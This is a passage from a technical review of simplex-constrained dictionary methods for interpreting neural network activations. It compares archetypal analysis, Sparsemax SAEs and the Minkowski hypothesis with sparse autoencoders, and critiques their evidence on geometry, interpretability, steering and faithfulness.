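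| What the vertices seem to distinguish | Atoms | Tokens won near vertices | Tokens won in the interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content words, function words, specialised terms | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| Simple, formal and complex syntax | 22 | 100% | 58% |
| Function words, nouns, predicates | 22 | 0% | 100% |
| Simple, formal third-person and instructional text | 10 | 0% | 84% |
| Third, first and second person | 6 | 98% | 16% |

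None of the three random groups passed either version, although one table caption in the paper mistakenly states that one did. Levinson calls the result of five against none the central finding, but it is weaker than it looks because there were only three random groups. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes among the 16 groups would still be real groups about 29% of the time. The tiny p-values in the paper (below 10⁻¹⁴ in several cases) come from comparing tokens within one group, so they don't show whether real groups pass more often than random ones. The random groups also had 17, 47 and 51 atoms, while the real ones had 4 to 26, and the best atom in a larger group is harder to beat.

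The test also favours the weights because three weights that sum to one contain two independent numbers, while a single atom supplies only one. Anything that varies in two dimensions could therefore pass, including a disc or a curved surface. A pass shows that the group encodes more than a single atom can, but not that the shape has corners. A comparison with the best *pair* of atoms would be fairer.

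### Pushing the model towards a vertex

For the causal test, Levinson moved Gemma's activation towards a vertex, let the model continue the text, and asked a second language model whether the continuation fit that vertex's label. Eight of the 13 groups had labels clear enough for this. Their scores ranged from 0.118 to 0.419. The random groups scored 0.150 to 0.358, and only one real group scored higher than all of them.

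That group, the one for grammatical person, is also the only one that both passed the prediction test and had a positive causal score. The other four groups that passed had no causal score because their labels were too unclear.

Even this group looks more like a line than a triangle. The second language model could not recognise the second-person vertex in unmodified text, although 78% of the near-vertex inputs lay close to it. The causal effect was mainly between the first-person and third-person vertices. In the interior, predictions from the weights were slightly worse than always guessing the average. An SAE could represent a line between "I" and "they" with one or two atoms.

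Levinson calls the findings preliminary and lists most of these caveats. The work covers one layer of one model. Simplex, the research organisation where Shai and Riechers work, supported it, so it is not fully independent of the earlier studies.

A test on artificial data adds some confidence in the search. Levinson trained a small transformer on five independent processes at once, and the search found a separate group of atoms for each, with an average R² of 0.61 between the group and the correct beliefs. Two of the five processes have round sets of beliefs, so the search can find discs as well as triangles. That makes it useful, but it also means that finding a group of atoms doesn't establish that the beliefs form a triangle.

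### Sums of several mixtures

A single simplex is unlikely to describe a whole activation, because a token usually has several properties at once. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that an activation is a sum of several weighted averages, each with its own vertices. For an image patch, one average might be over animals, another over colours and a third over textures. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all points formed by adding one point from each of several shapes.

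The constraint requires the weights within each active group to be non-negative and sum to one, and only a few groups are active for any activation. Simplicial embeddings have a similar structure by design. The hypothesis is that ordinary vision transformers develop this structure without being designed to.

An example with two triangles shows what this adds. The activation has four dimensions, the first two for the animal and the last two for its colour:

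- rabbit (0, 0, 0, 0), dog (4, 0, 0, 0), bird (0, 4, 0, 0)
- brown (0, 0, 1, 1), white (0, 0, 5, 1), black (0, 0, 1, 5)

A white bird is (0, 4, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 5, 1) = (0, 4, 5, 1). All nine combinations of an animal and a colour are corners of the sum. The activation (1, 2, 3, 2) is a mixture of the three animals, with weights 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and of the three colours, with weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

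As with the earlier box of independent concepts, a single simplex with vertices inside the data would need a vertex at every corner, and "bird" would be spread over three of them. Modeling the two groups separately takes only six vertices. With ten triangles, separate groups would take 30 vertices, while a single simplex would need up to 59,049.

The weights in each group are non-negative, so an ordinary SAE with the six vertices as atoms could produce the same code. Good reconstructions from an SAE are therefore not evidence against the hypothesis. However, the SAE's cone also contains activations with "bird" at twice its normal strength, which lie outside the sum of triangles.

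### The argument from attention

An attention head outputs a convex combination of value vectors. A linear map then takes the result into activation space, which moves the vertices but leaves the weights of the combination unchanged. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads, so its output always lies in a Minkowski sum of convex hulls, one per head, as Fel and colleagues prove.

This is correct, but it doesn't establish a claim about concepts. The value vectors come from the patches of the current image, so the vertices differ from image to image. A dictionary needs the same vertices for every image, which the attention formula doesn't provide. A layer's activation also includes contributions from earlier layers and from the feedforward layer, neither of which is a weighted average.

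The proof that an attention head fills its hull assumes that the head can produce any pattern of attention weights. In the base version of DINOv2, a head attends to 261 tokens using 64-dimensional queries, so it can't produce every pattern. The head may still fill its hull, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

DINOv2's training gives a second reason to expect mixtures, though it does not require the activations themselves to be mixtures. Two output networks each score the activations against about 128,000 prototypes, and softmax turns the scores into weights. These networks have several layers of their own, so they can produce such weights from activations that are not mixtures. The argument also does not apply to transformers trained without this objective.

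### What DINOv2's activations look like

The study of DINOv2 began with an Archetypal SAE of 32,000 atoms, with about eight active per token. The SAE explained over 88% of the variance, but its atoms were less evenly spread than the superposition hypothesis would suggest. Within a single image, the patch activations formed a smooth, low-dimensional cloud, which stayed smooth after the researchers removed the directions that encode position. These observations led them to the Minkowski hypothesis, which they tested in three ways.

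Fel and colleagues first compared two kinds of path between pairs of tokens. Straight lines soon moved away from the data, while paths that hop between neighbouring tokens stayed close. They interpret the hopping paths as walks along the faces of polytopes, but such paths stay near the data almost by construction, because every stop is a data point. The straight lines count against the hypothesis that activations fill a Minkowski sum of convex shapes. Such a sum is itself convex, so if they did, a straight line between two activations would never leave the data. The observation fits only a weaker version, in which different tokens use different groups and the activations occupy a union of smaller regions.

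In the second test, archetypal analysis with ten vertices per image reconstructed the tokens at least as well as the SAE did, even though it constrains both the weights and the vertices. This is a good result for such a strict method, but the comparison is uneven because archetypal analysis fitted ten new vertices to each image of 261 tokens, while the SAE used one dictionary for all of ImageNet. PCA with nine components would also do at least as well as ten vertices. The test shows that the tokens of one image lie close to a low-dimensional flat region, but not whether that region has corners.

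The third test measured which archetypes tend to be active together. After clustering, the archetypes formed blocks, as they should if each block belongs to one group of the sum. The 2026 version of the paper includes this pattern in its definition of the hypothesis. But clustering places similar archetypes next to each other, so some blocks are likely to appear in any data where certain combinations are common.

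Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the results "compatible evidence, not proof" in a longer first version of the paper, and they present the idea as a working hypothesis in the published version.

One of its predictions would be easier to test than the shape of the activations. If a concept is a point, moving an activation towards it should strengthen the concept until the activation reaches that point, and moving further should weaken it. If a concept is a direction, there is no such point past which it should weaken. Steering with SAE atoms does tend to stop working or backfire when the push is too strong, and Fel and colleagues suggest that this could be because concepts are points. Another possible explanation is that any large change disturbs the network.

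### One region, several explanations

Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer may not reveal which mixtures produced them. Take two triangles in the same plane:

- (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1)
- (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0)

Their nine sums include the point (1, 1) three times, and the other six are the corners of a hexagon. Now take three line segments instead:

- from (1, 0) to (2, 0)
- from (0, 0) to (0, 1)
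- from (0, 0) to (−1, 1)

Their sum is the same hexagon. The activation (2, 1) could therefore be the second option of one three-way concept plus the first option of another, or two yes-or-no concepts present and a third absent. Both explanations use six vertices and have no error. Fel and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is general.

The animals and colours in the earlier example do not have this problem, because the two triangles occupy separate dimensions. One can add a vector to all the animals and subtract it from all the colours, but no corner can move from one group to the other. The ambiguity is serious when many groups share few dimensions, which is the situation the superposition hypothesis describes.

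How often activations fall in each part of the region could help identify the separate averages, if we assume something about the concepts, such as that they are independent. Fel and colleagues recommend looking at earlier layers and at the attention weights, where these averages exist before the network adds them up. That would work for averages that attention heads compute, but a concept need not correspond to one head. None of the simplex methods in earlier sections uses this information, because they work from the activations alone.

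### Corners in random data

Finding a simplex in many dimensions is not surprising in itself. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and K points in at least K − 1 dimensions form a simplex, barring coincidences. A model's average activations for mammals, birds and fish will form a triangle, but so will its average activations for three random sets of words. The triangle will often look regular too, because random vectors of length one in 768 dimensions are nearly the same distance apart (1.41, give or take 0.03).

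As one argument for the Minkowski hypothesis, Fel and colleagues cite research in which a language model's categories form polytopes. The polytopes alone are weak support, because random categories would form them too. Stronger evidence would relate the shape to something outside it, such as the meanings of the categories or the model's predictions. Mess3 provides such evidence, because theory specified the position of every belief beforehand and the fit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels.

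A purely geometric search can select groups by coincidence. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, three random groups passed the selection, compared with 13 real ones. If coincidences are equally common among the real groups, they probably account for about three of the 13.

Another of Levinson's checks, which measures whether Gemma's next-token predictions differ more between vertices than within one, gives weaker evidence. A ratio above 1 means that they do. All 13 real groups had ratios above 1, but so did the random groups, at 1.108 to 1.329. Eight of the real groups, including the one for grammatical person (1.037), had lower ratios than every random group. Levinson therefore treats the ratio only as a sanity check.

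### Curves that look like corners

Suppose the activations for a concept are spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and an SAE has three atoms for it, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The points at 0, 60 and 120 degrees have the exact codes (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Dividing each code by its sum changes only the middle one, which becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0).

These codes look like a triangle with three pure concepts at its corners and mixtures along its edges, but no point on the circle is special. Rotating the atoms by 10 degrees would make three different points the "pure concepts". Here, the empty interior distinguishes the circle from a filled triangle, but this test wouldn't always work, because a curved surface that bulges between three atoms would also fill the interior.

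When atoms divide a curve or surface among themselves like this, researchers say they *tile* it. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that the atoms tiled it. With 4, 8 or 24 atoms, each atom was active on its own arc. The loss kept falling slightly as they added atoms, and dozens of atoms could tile the circle.

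They worry mainly that common curves could use up atoms that rarer concepts need. In their model, the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a curve tiled by n atoms is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, extra atoms increasingly go to the common curves. In one simulation with a single curved concept, an SAE with 100 million atoms discovered only 3 million concepts.

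It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues let the toy points vary in both direction and distance from the origin, the SAEs did not tile, and the loss levelled off after a few atoms. Real activations may well vary in both too.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that activations for ages, temperatures, days and colours form smooth curves or surfaces in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Colours, for example, lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. The curves also affect the model's behaviour. Moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" gradually changed the model's predictions.

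The study models an activation as a sum of points from several such surfaces. This is close to the Minkowski hypothesis, except that the pieces are curved and needn't have corners. An SAE can then represent a surface in several ways:

- In *capture*, the same few atoms are active everywhere on the surface, and their coefficients give the position.
- In tiling, each atom covers one part of the surface.
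- In *dilution*, many redundant atoms are active at once, some selective and some not.

On artificial data made of known surfaces, the number of active atoms determined which of these occurred. Capture was best with about four active atoms per input. With fewer, unrelated groups of atoms shared the surfaces, and with many more, dilution occurred. SAEs on real models mostly showed a fragmented mix of capture and tiling, so examining single atoms rarely reveals the surface. The study therefore recommends searching for groups of atoms whose activity is strongly correlated or anti-correlated.

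A simplex-constrained dictionary would also have to tile a curved surface. K-Deep Simplex does this deliberately, and SpaDE, which assumes that concepts lie at different distances from its prototypes, would probably spread several prototypes along the curve. The weights can still be good coordinates, but they would give a position on the curve rather than the proportions of separate ingredients. For example, the steering experiment suggests that "half Wednesday and half Thursday" is a sensible description of a point between the two.

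One way to tell corners from tiles is to fit the vertices several times from independent starting points. Real corners should turn up in the same places each time, whereas on an evenly covered circle any rotation of the vertices fits equally well. The manifold study suggests that this freedom is one reason why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different atoms. By the same reasoning, the stable archetypes that Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues report in image classifiers would be evidence for real corners, provided that the runs did not share a starting point. That evidence would be modest, because activations spread unevenly along a curve could also make the vertices land in the same places.

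## Does the constraint make concepts easier to understand?

Mørup and Hansen claimed in 2010 that archetypal analysis is as interpretable as clustering but doesn't force each data point into a single cluster. Simplex methods could be easier to interpret than SAEs because researchers can illustrate a vertex with nearby examples and read the weights as percentages. The weights also have a fixed total, so increasing one vertex's weight means decreasing the weight of others.

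### Illustrating a vertex

Researchers usually illustrate an SAE atom, which is a direction, with the inputs on which its entry is largest, though these may be extreme cases. Since a vertex is a point, they can illustrate it with the words or images whose activations are nearest to it.

A vertex is easier to understand only if there are activations near it. Constraining the weights to the simplex doesn't ensure that. Constraining each dictionary element to be a mixture of real activations helps, but the mixture may still not resemble any of them. The locality penalty in K-Deep Simplex addresses the problem more directly.

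The best evidence that points are easy to label comes from a related method. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides the activations of two language models into up to 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions of variation around it. For each region in a sample, the language model GPT-5-mini read 25 typical contexts and labelled the region as a broad theme, such as films, or a narrow pattern, such as the word "in". The researchers checked these labels against those of graduate students. Neither the students nor GPT-5-mini often chose the option "no pattern". In the SAEs used for comparison, an average of 75% of the active entries could not be interpreted directly from the context.

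The method applies the simplex constraint only to an activation's shares of the regions, which are non-negative and sum to one. Movement around each centre is unconstrained. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using points as concepts than for the simplex constraint.

The main objection to illustrating a vertex by its neighbours is that a vertex is a point, which represents a whole activation. If the nearest images all show white birds, the vertex could stand for "white", "bird" or both. An SAE atom's top examples can also be ambiguous, but they only need to share one direction, so their other properties can vary more freely.

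Clear labels also don't guarantee that a vertex matters to the network. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, a language model labelled the vertices of each group in 20 separate rounds. Only one of the 13 groups had at least two vertices with consistent labels, and five had at least one vertex with inconsistent labels. The group with the clearest labels distinguished instructions, promotional text and metadata. It failed both versions of the prediction test and had the lowest steering score.

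### Percentages of what?

Weights share a fixed scale from 0 to 1, which SAE coefficients lack, but reading them as percentages works best when the underlying quantity is a proportion. In the chemistry example, the weights matched the proportions of three alcohols in a mixture, and in the Mess3 experiment, the positions in the triangle were probabilities. Most concepts are not proportions of a whole. For example, a photograph can show both a dog and a lawn without either making the other less present.

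Suppose one concept adds (4, 0) to the activation when fully present and another adds (0, 4). The table covers two dictionaries, each a triangle with a vertex at the origin. For each dictionary, it gives the weights of the point in the triangle nearest to the activation, in the order origin, first concept, second concept.

| Activation | What is present | Vertices at (4, 0) and (0, 4) | Vertices at (8, 0) and (0, 8) |
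|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | first concept, fully | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| (2, 2) | both, at half strength | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| (4, 4) | both, fully | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

When the weights must sum to one, they show each concept's share of the mixture but not how strongly it is present. For example, two concepts at half strength get the same weights as the same two at full strength.

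The larger triangle fixes this, because a fully present concept always has a weight of 0.5. But no activation lies near (8, 0) or (0, 8), so no activation is a good example of either vertex. With more independent concepts, the vertices would have to lie even further out. A dictionary therefore can't have both weights that measure strength and vertices that resemble real activations, unless the concepts exclude one another or the code has a separate simplex for each group of concepts.

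A vertex's weight in the mixture also doesn't measure its influence on the output. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a later linear layer gives the three vertices scores of 1, 1 and 30. The activation's score is 0.5 + 0.4 + 3 = 3.9, and the vertex with 10% of the weight contributes 77% of it. Wedenborg and colleagues present archetypal weights as explanations of individual decisions, but explaining a decision also requires knowing how each archetype affects later layers.

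### Competition and forced correlations

In an SAE, several near-duplicate atoms can all be strongly active on the same input. On the simplex, one weight can rise only if others fall, which should discourage duplicates and make atoms more selective. SpaDE's high F1 scores are the best evidence for this, although the concepts in those experiments were already mutually exclusive.

The drawback is that the weights compete even when the concepts don't. The total is always one, so its covariance with any single weight is zero. Writing out that covariance for the first weight gives

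Var(w₁) + Cov(w₁, w₂) + … + Cov(w₁, w_K) = 0

and therefore

Cov(w₁, w₂) + … + Cov(w₁, w_K) = −Var(w₁)

Any weight that varies must be negatively correlated with at least one other weight. With two vertices, the correlation is −1. With K vertices whose weights have equal variance, the average correlation is −1/(K − 1). For example, dividing three independent amounts with the same distribution by their total produces weights with a correlation of −0.5 between any two.

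The constraint can also produce spurious positive correlations. Suppose concepts A and B always have an amount of 1, while the amount of C is sometimes 1 and sometimes 8. The weights are then either 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33 or 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The weights of A and B rise and fall together, although only the amount of C changes. The statistician Karl Pearson warned about such correlations in 1897, as *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data* (2023) recounts.

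A large dictionary weakens the effect on average. With 200 equally variable weights, the average correlation between two weights is −0.005. *Compositional Covariance Shrinkage and Regularised Partial Correlations* (2022) reports a similar decline in a related measure. In a worst-case simulation with uncorrelated data, the false signal between two parts fell from 0.69 with three parts to 0.001 with 770. But the effect can still be strong among a few vertices when codes are sparse. Among tokens that use only the same two vertices, the two weights have a correlation of −1, regardless of dictionary size.

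This matters because researchers use correlations between entries to find related concepts. A negative correlation between two archetypes may indicate that the network treats them as alternatives, or it may only reflect the constraint. TopK SAEs have a milder version of the problem. If exactly k entries are active on every input, the same equation applies to whether each entry is active, but not to its coefficient.

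### Log-ratios and their limits

Statisticians call data made up of shares of a total *compositional*. The standard remedy for false correlations, which John Aitchison introduced in the 1980s, is to analyse ratios of shares. In the example with A, B and C, the ratio of A to B is 1 in both cases, so neither changed relative to the other.

The simplest version is the pairwise log-ratio, ln(wᵢ/wⱼ). The centred log-ratio, which *An Explicit Link between Extreme Value Theory and Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) defines along with it, compares each weight with the geometric mean of all the weights:

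ln(wᵢ/g), where g = (w₁ · w₂ · … · w_K)^(1/K)

*Large Covariance Estimation for Compositional Data via Composition-Adjusted Thresholding* (2016) reports a test on simulated data with no true correlations. Correlations between centred log-ratios clustered around zero, while correlations between the raw shares included many outliers that looked real.

Log-ratios are defined only for positive weights, which is a serious problem for sparse codes. The Sparsemax SAE uses an average of 24 out of 49,152 concepts on ImageNet, so in almost every pair of concepts at least one weight is zero. Replacing zeros with a small number makes the result depend on that number. If the other weight is 0.5, replacing the zero with 0.001 gives a log-ratio of 6.2, and replacing it with 0.000001 gives 13.1.

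Centred log-ratios also spread errors. *Log-Ratio Propagation on the Simplex* (2026) points out that an error in one weight changes the geometric mean, and therefore every coordinate. If one of ten weights is 100 times too small, the other nine coordinates are each 0.46 too high.

For sparsemax, a simpler remedy than log-ratios is to compare the differences between active weights. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every active score, so the difference between two active weights equals the difference between their scores. In the earlier example, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 gave weights of 0.65, 0.35, 0 and 0. Raising the third score to 1.1 changes the weights to about 0.47, 0.17, 0.37 and 0. The first two scores are unchanged, and the difference between their weights is still 0.3, but the ratio of those weights rises from 1.9 to 2.8.

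With softmax, the log-ratio equals the difference between the scores. Comparing the scores directly works for either encoder and also avoids the problem of zeros. Archetypal analysis produces no such scores, so the problem remains there.

### Moving an activation towards a vertex

One way to test an interpretation is by steering, as in the codebook experiments. If a concept is a direction d, the usual method adds some of it:

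x + αd

If a concept is a vertex v, one can instead move the activation part of the way towards it:

x + ε(v − x) = (1 − ε)x + εv

For ε between 0 and 1, an activation that starts inside the hull stays inside it. The weights of the other concepts all shrink to 1 − ε times their original values, so their ratios stay the same.

The point (1, 2) in the original triangle has weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 on (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Moving it halfway to (4, 0) gives (2.5, 1), with weights of 0.125, 0.625 and 0.25. Adding 3 along the direction (1, 0) instead gives (4, 2), which is outside the triangle but has the same second coordinate. Moving towards a vertex therefore prevents overshooting, but it shrinks the other weights and any part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. At ε = 1, every input has the same activation at that position, so all information specific to the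 input is lost there.

Removing a concept also affects the others. If we remove a vertex with weight w and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, each is multiplied by 1/(1 − w). Removing (0, 4) from the mixture for (1, 2) doubles the other two weights and gives (2, 0). An SAE can remove one atom's contribution without changing the others.

The two methods also change the activation's length differently. If x and v have the same length and are at right angles, their midpoint is 29% shorter than either, while their sum is 41% longer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found in seven language models that concepts depend mainly on an activation's direction, but that its length affects the stability and later effects of steering. A fair comparison of the two methods would therefore need to control for length.

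Activations inside the hull can also be unrealistic. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied activations from which a language model predicts roughly normal distributions of numbers. Moving activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700 produced a mean of 500 partway, but the predicted distribution was much too wide. The realistic activations lie on a curve, so the straight line between two of them passes through unrealistic ones.

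### Steering experiments

Shafran and colleagues ran the closest test of moving towards a point, using the second formula with the centre of a region as v. They report that this steers Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B better than SAE entries do in most settings, typically with twice the score for coherence and fit to the concept. This is promising for points, but the comparison changes both the target and the way of moving towards it. Interpolating towards scaled SAE atoms, or adding the region centres as directions, would help separate the two effects.

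*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* uses simplex vertices but doesn't interpolate. Levinson computed a direction from the decoded vertex and added it at scales of 1, 5 and 20. For the grammatical-person group, the continuation matched the target in 67% of cases when steering one way between first and third person, and in 43% when steering the other way. The experiment provides little evidence about whether staying inside the hull helps, because adding a scaled direction doesn't keep the activation there.

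Fel and colleagues' figure contrasting the two kinds of steering is a diagram of what the Minkowski hypothesis predicts, not a measurement. Additive steering does have side effects. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that adding the same vector at every step can make a model repeat a word such as "Since" over and over. Weakening the steering as the text went on reduced the problem in that study, so a bounded target isn't the only solution.

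### Tests with people and automated scores

No published human study appears to compare simplex weights or archetypes with SAE codes. Researchers could compare them by showing people the strongest entries of each code and asking them to predict which new inputs would activate an entry, or how the model would respond.

The only direct comparison with an automated score appears to be Wang and colleagues' work on CLIP. Their *monosemanticity score* measures how similar the images that activate an entry are to one another, giving more weight to those that activate it strongly. The Sparsemax SAE averages 0.35, compared with 0.16 for the ReLU SAE, 0.12 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for TopK. The highest-scoring single entries are much closer, at 0.96 for the Sparsemax SAE and 0.92 for ReLU.

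The difference in averages is large, but the score is biased towards narrow entries. An entry that responds only to near-identical photographs of one swimming pool would score higher than one that responds to swimming pools in general. A simplex code that splits concepts into small pieces could therefore score well without being easier to understand.

Automated scores also need a comparison with an untrained dictionary, because Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with frozen random atoms scored almost as well as fully trained ones. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that, of the measures they evaluated, only their own two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

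The first measure matches each human-labelled attribute with a small set of entries, so an attribute that several entries share still counts. The second checks whether the matched entries switch on or off as expected between two images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. In SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less accurately to the changes.

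These image pairs would suit simplex codes well because they could reveal false competition between entries. If the entry for the stripes gains weight, other entries have to lose it, so the entry for the bird's red wing might weaken or switch off even though the wing is the same in both pictures. A test should therefore also track the entries for attributes that did not change.

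## Are simplex methods more faithful or sparser than sparse autoencoders?

The published experiments don't establish that simplex methods are more faithful or sparser than SAEs. A simplex method is more faithful if it preserves the network's behaviour better with the same number of active atoms, and sparser if it preserves that behaviour equally well with fewer. The most favourable result comes from CLIP, where sparsemax weights preserved accuracy better than the alternatives, but the experiment didn't match the number of active atoms across methods.

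### What would a fair test look like?

Error and sparsity trade off against each other, so comparing two methods at one sparsity level each rarely shows which is better. If one method has an error of 10% with 20 active atoms and another has 8% with 40, either could be better. A fair test would train each method at several sparsity levels, such as an average of 16, 32, 64 and 128 active atoms (L0), and plot error against L0. Readers could then compare the methods' errors at the same L0, and the L0 each needs to reach the same error.

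Sparsemax has no k to set, but one can adjust the multiplier on its scores until the average L0 is 32. The other conditions need some care too:

- *Activations.* All methods should use the same layer, tokens and preprocessing. Centring matters especially for the Sparsemax SAE, whose encoder has no offset.
- *Dictionary size.* Equal numbers of atoms don't mean equal numbers of parameters. With 24,576 atoms on GPT-2 Small, an ordinary SAE has about 38 million parameters and the Sparsemax SAE about 21 million, because its keys and values share one concept matrix. A fair test should report both numbers.
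- *Training budget.* Wang and colleagues trained their CLIP dictionaries on 2.6 million patches, about 1% of the patches in ImageNet's training photographs. A ranking after so little training may not last.
- *Baselines.* TopK avoids the shrinkage that adds to a ReLU SAE's error, but *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that atoms which stop winning the selection also stop learning. A TopK baseline therefore needs an extra loss that revives them, or part of its dictionary goes to waste.

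For stability, runs should start from different dictionaries, unlike those in the Archetypal SAE experiments.

### How can a small error change the model's behaviour?

Squared error weights every direction in activation space equally, but later layers depend on some directions more than others. Suppose an activation is (10, 1) and the next layer uses only the second coordinate. Reconstructing it as (10, 0) gives an error of about 1% of the squared length but loses everything the next layer uses, while reconstructing it as (8, 1) gives an error of about 4% and doesn't affect the next layer's output.

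A low average error can also hide a few bad reconstructions. If a simplex method's hull is too small, 99% of activations might have an error of 1% while the rest lie far outside the hull and have an error of 50%. The average error would still be only about 1.5%.

The CLIP experiments of Wang and colleagues show the two measures disagreeing in practice. When their classification test keeps all 49,152 concepts, it doesn't use class labels to select any, so it avoids the possible leak in the versions with only a few. Averaging these accuracies over all 11 datasets gives the last column:

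| SAE | Unexplained variance | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9.8% | 5.3 |
| Sparsemax | 12.9% | 3.1 |
| TopK | 16.9% | 17.0 |
| BatchTopK | 27.8% | 7.0 |

The ReLU SAE has the lowest error, but the Sparsemax SAE preserves more accuracy. BatchTopK has the highest error but loses far less accuracy than TopK.

The Sparsemax SAE has the highest accuracy of all the SAEs on nine of the 11 datasets, which is the best evidence that simplex weights can be more faithful. However, nearly half of its average lead over the ReLU SAE comes from one dataset of sketches, where its accuracy is 42.3% and the ReLU SAE's is 31.0%. The SAEs also differ in how many concepts they use.

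### Tests of behaviour

The replacement test is the simplest of the causal tests. Researchers often summarise it as the share of the loss recovered:

(loss with zeros − loss with x̂)/(loss with zeros − normal loss)

Here "zeros" means replacing the activation with a vector of zeros. The share of loss recovered can make a method look better than it is. If the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 10.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.3, the share recovered is 96%. But that increase of 0.3 is about the difference in loss between ordinary models with 410 million and 160 million parameters in the codebook experiments. The raw increase in loss is therefore more informative.

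Replacing activations with their reconstructions tests the whole code at once, so it can't show whether any single entry matches its label. To test one entry, researchers set it to zero and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the label. With a simplex method, they can either redistribute the removed weight among the other active vertices or drop it, which moves the reconstruction towards the origin. A comparison with SAEs should report results for both options.

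SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight evaluations of SAEs on language models. One starts with a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting a person's profession. It then ablates the few dictionary entries most related to the cue and measures whether the classifier improves. Across the SAEs tested, a better trade-off between error and sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on such tasks. Lower error therefore wouldn't show that a simplex method is more useful than an SAE. No SAEBench results for a simplex method appear to have been published.

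### The published comparisons

The table lists the main comparisons on trained networks. "None" means that no result appears to be published.

| Study | Constraint | Model | Dictionary size | L0 matched? | Reconstruction | Model behaviour | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindupur and colleagues, SpaDE | weights | small grammar transformer | 256 | curves over L0 | curves for each part of speech | none | none |
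| The same | weights | DINOv2 | 200 | not reported | none | none | none |
| Wang and colleagues, Sparsemax SAE | weights | GPT-2 Small | 3,072 to 24,576 | no | lowest error at every size | smallest change in loss in 7 of 8 cases, ignoring signs | none |
| The same | weights | CLIP | 49,152 | roughly, on one dataset | worse than ReLU, better than TopK | least accuracy lost on average | none |
| Fel and colleagues, RA-SAE | atoms, relaxed | DINOv2 | 2,000 | yes | 89.3% of variance, TopK 89.5% | none | 0.927, TopK 0.542, but with a shared start |
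| Brzozowski and Chung, Archetypal SAE | atoms | Pythia-160M | 4,096 in the convergence test | yes, both TopK | 75.8% of variance, TopK 93.7% | none | 0.830, TopK 0.800, or 0.888 with a shared start |
| Fel, Wang and colleagues, archetypal analysis | both | DINOv2 | 10 per image, SAE 32,000 | roughly | at least as good as the SAE | none | none |

Some studies measured behaviour and others matched L0 across sparsity levels, but none did both.

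For methods that constrain the weights, the results on GPT-2 and CLIP both suggest better faithfulness. The GPT-2 results are weaker evidence because they jump between dictionary sizes without explanation and L0 is missing. SpaDE's results measure how well single dictionary entries match labels, so they aren't evidence about faithfulness.

Nothing suggests that constraining the atoms improves faithfulness or sparsity. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has other benefits, such as atoms that are easier to visualise.

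With both constraints, the only comparison is the uneven one that gave archetypal analysis a new dictionary for every image.

### How much does the sum rule save?

L0 counts the active atoms, but a description also has to say which atoms they are and how much of each to use. One can add these up in bits. Suppose an SAE has 24,576 atoms and uses 32 of them for an activation. Naming the 32 takes

log₂ (24,576 choose 32) ≈ 349 bits

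and storing 32 coefficients at 8 bits each takes another 256, for a total of 605. If the coefficients must sum to one, the last follows from the other 31. That saves 8 bits, or about 1%. Using one atom fewer would save almost 18 bits, so the sum rule is worth less than half an atom.

This doesn't understate the saving, even though weights that sum to one can't all be large, because a cap on their sum has nearly the same effect. If every weight is a positive multiple of 1/256, there are (255 choose 31) ways for 32 weights to sum to exactly one, and choosing among them takes 132 bits. If the sum can be anything up to one, there are exactly eight times as many ways, which adds only 3 bits. An SAE's codes also have a largest sum on any given dataset, so such a cap can apply to them.

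Converting an SAE code into a simplex code doesn't shorten it either. The extra vertex is always at the origin and its weight is one minus the sum of the other weights, so encoding the vertex and its weight takes no extra bits.

A more general reason not to expect much from the sum rule is that every code in the simplex is also a valid SAE code for the same atoms, because SAE codes only have to be non-negative. (Rescaling the atoms to length one changes the coefficients but not L0.) With a perfect encoder and perfect training, an SAE would do at least as well as a simplex method at any given L0. A simplex method can only do better if the constraint helps training find better atoms or helps the encoder choose better codes. This is possible because neither training nor the encoder is perfect in practice. The ablation by Wang and colleagues is some evidence that it does happen, although L0 probably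 changed too.

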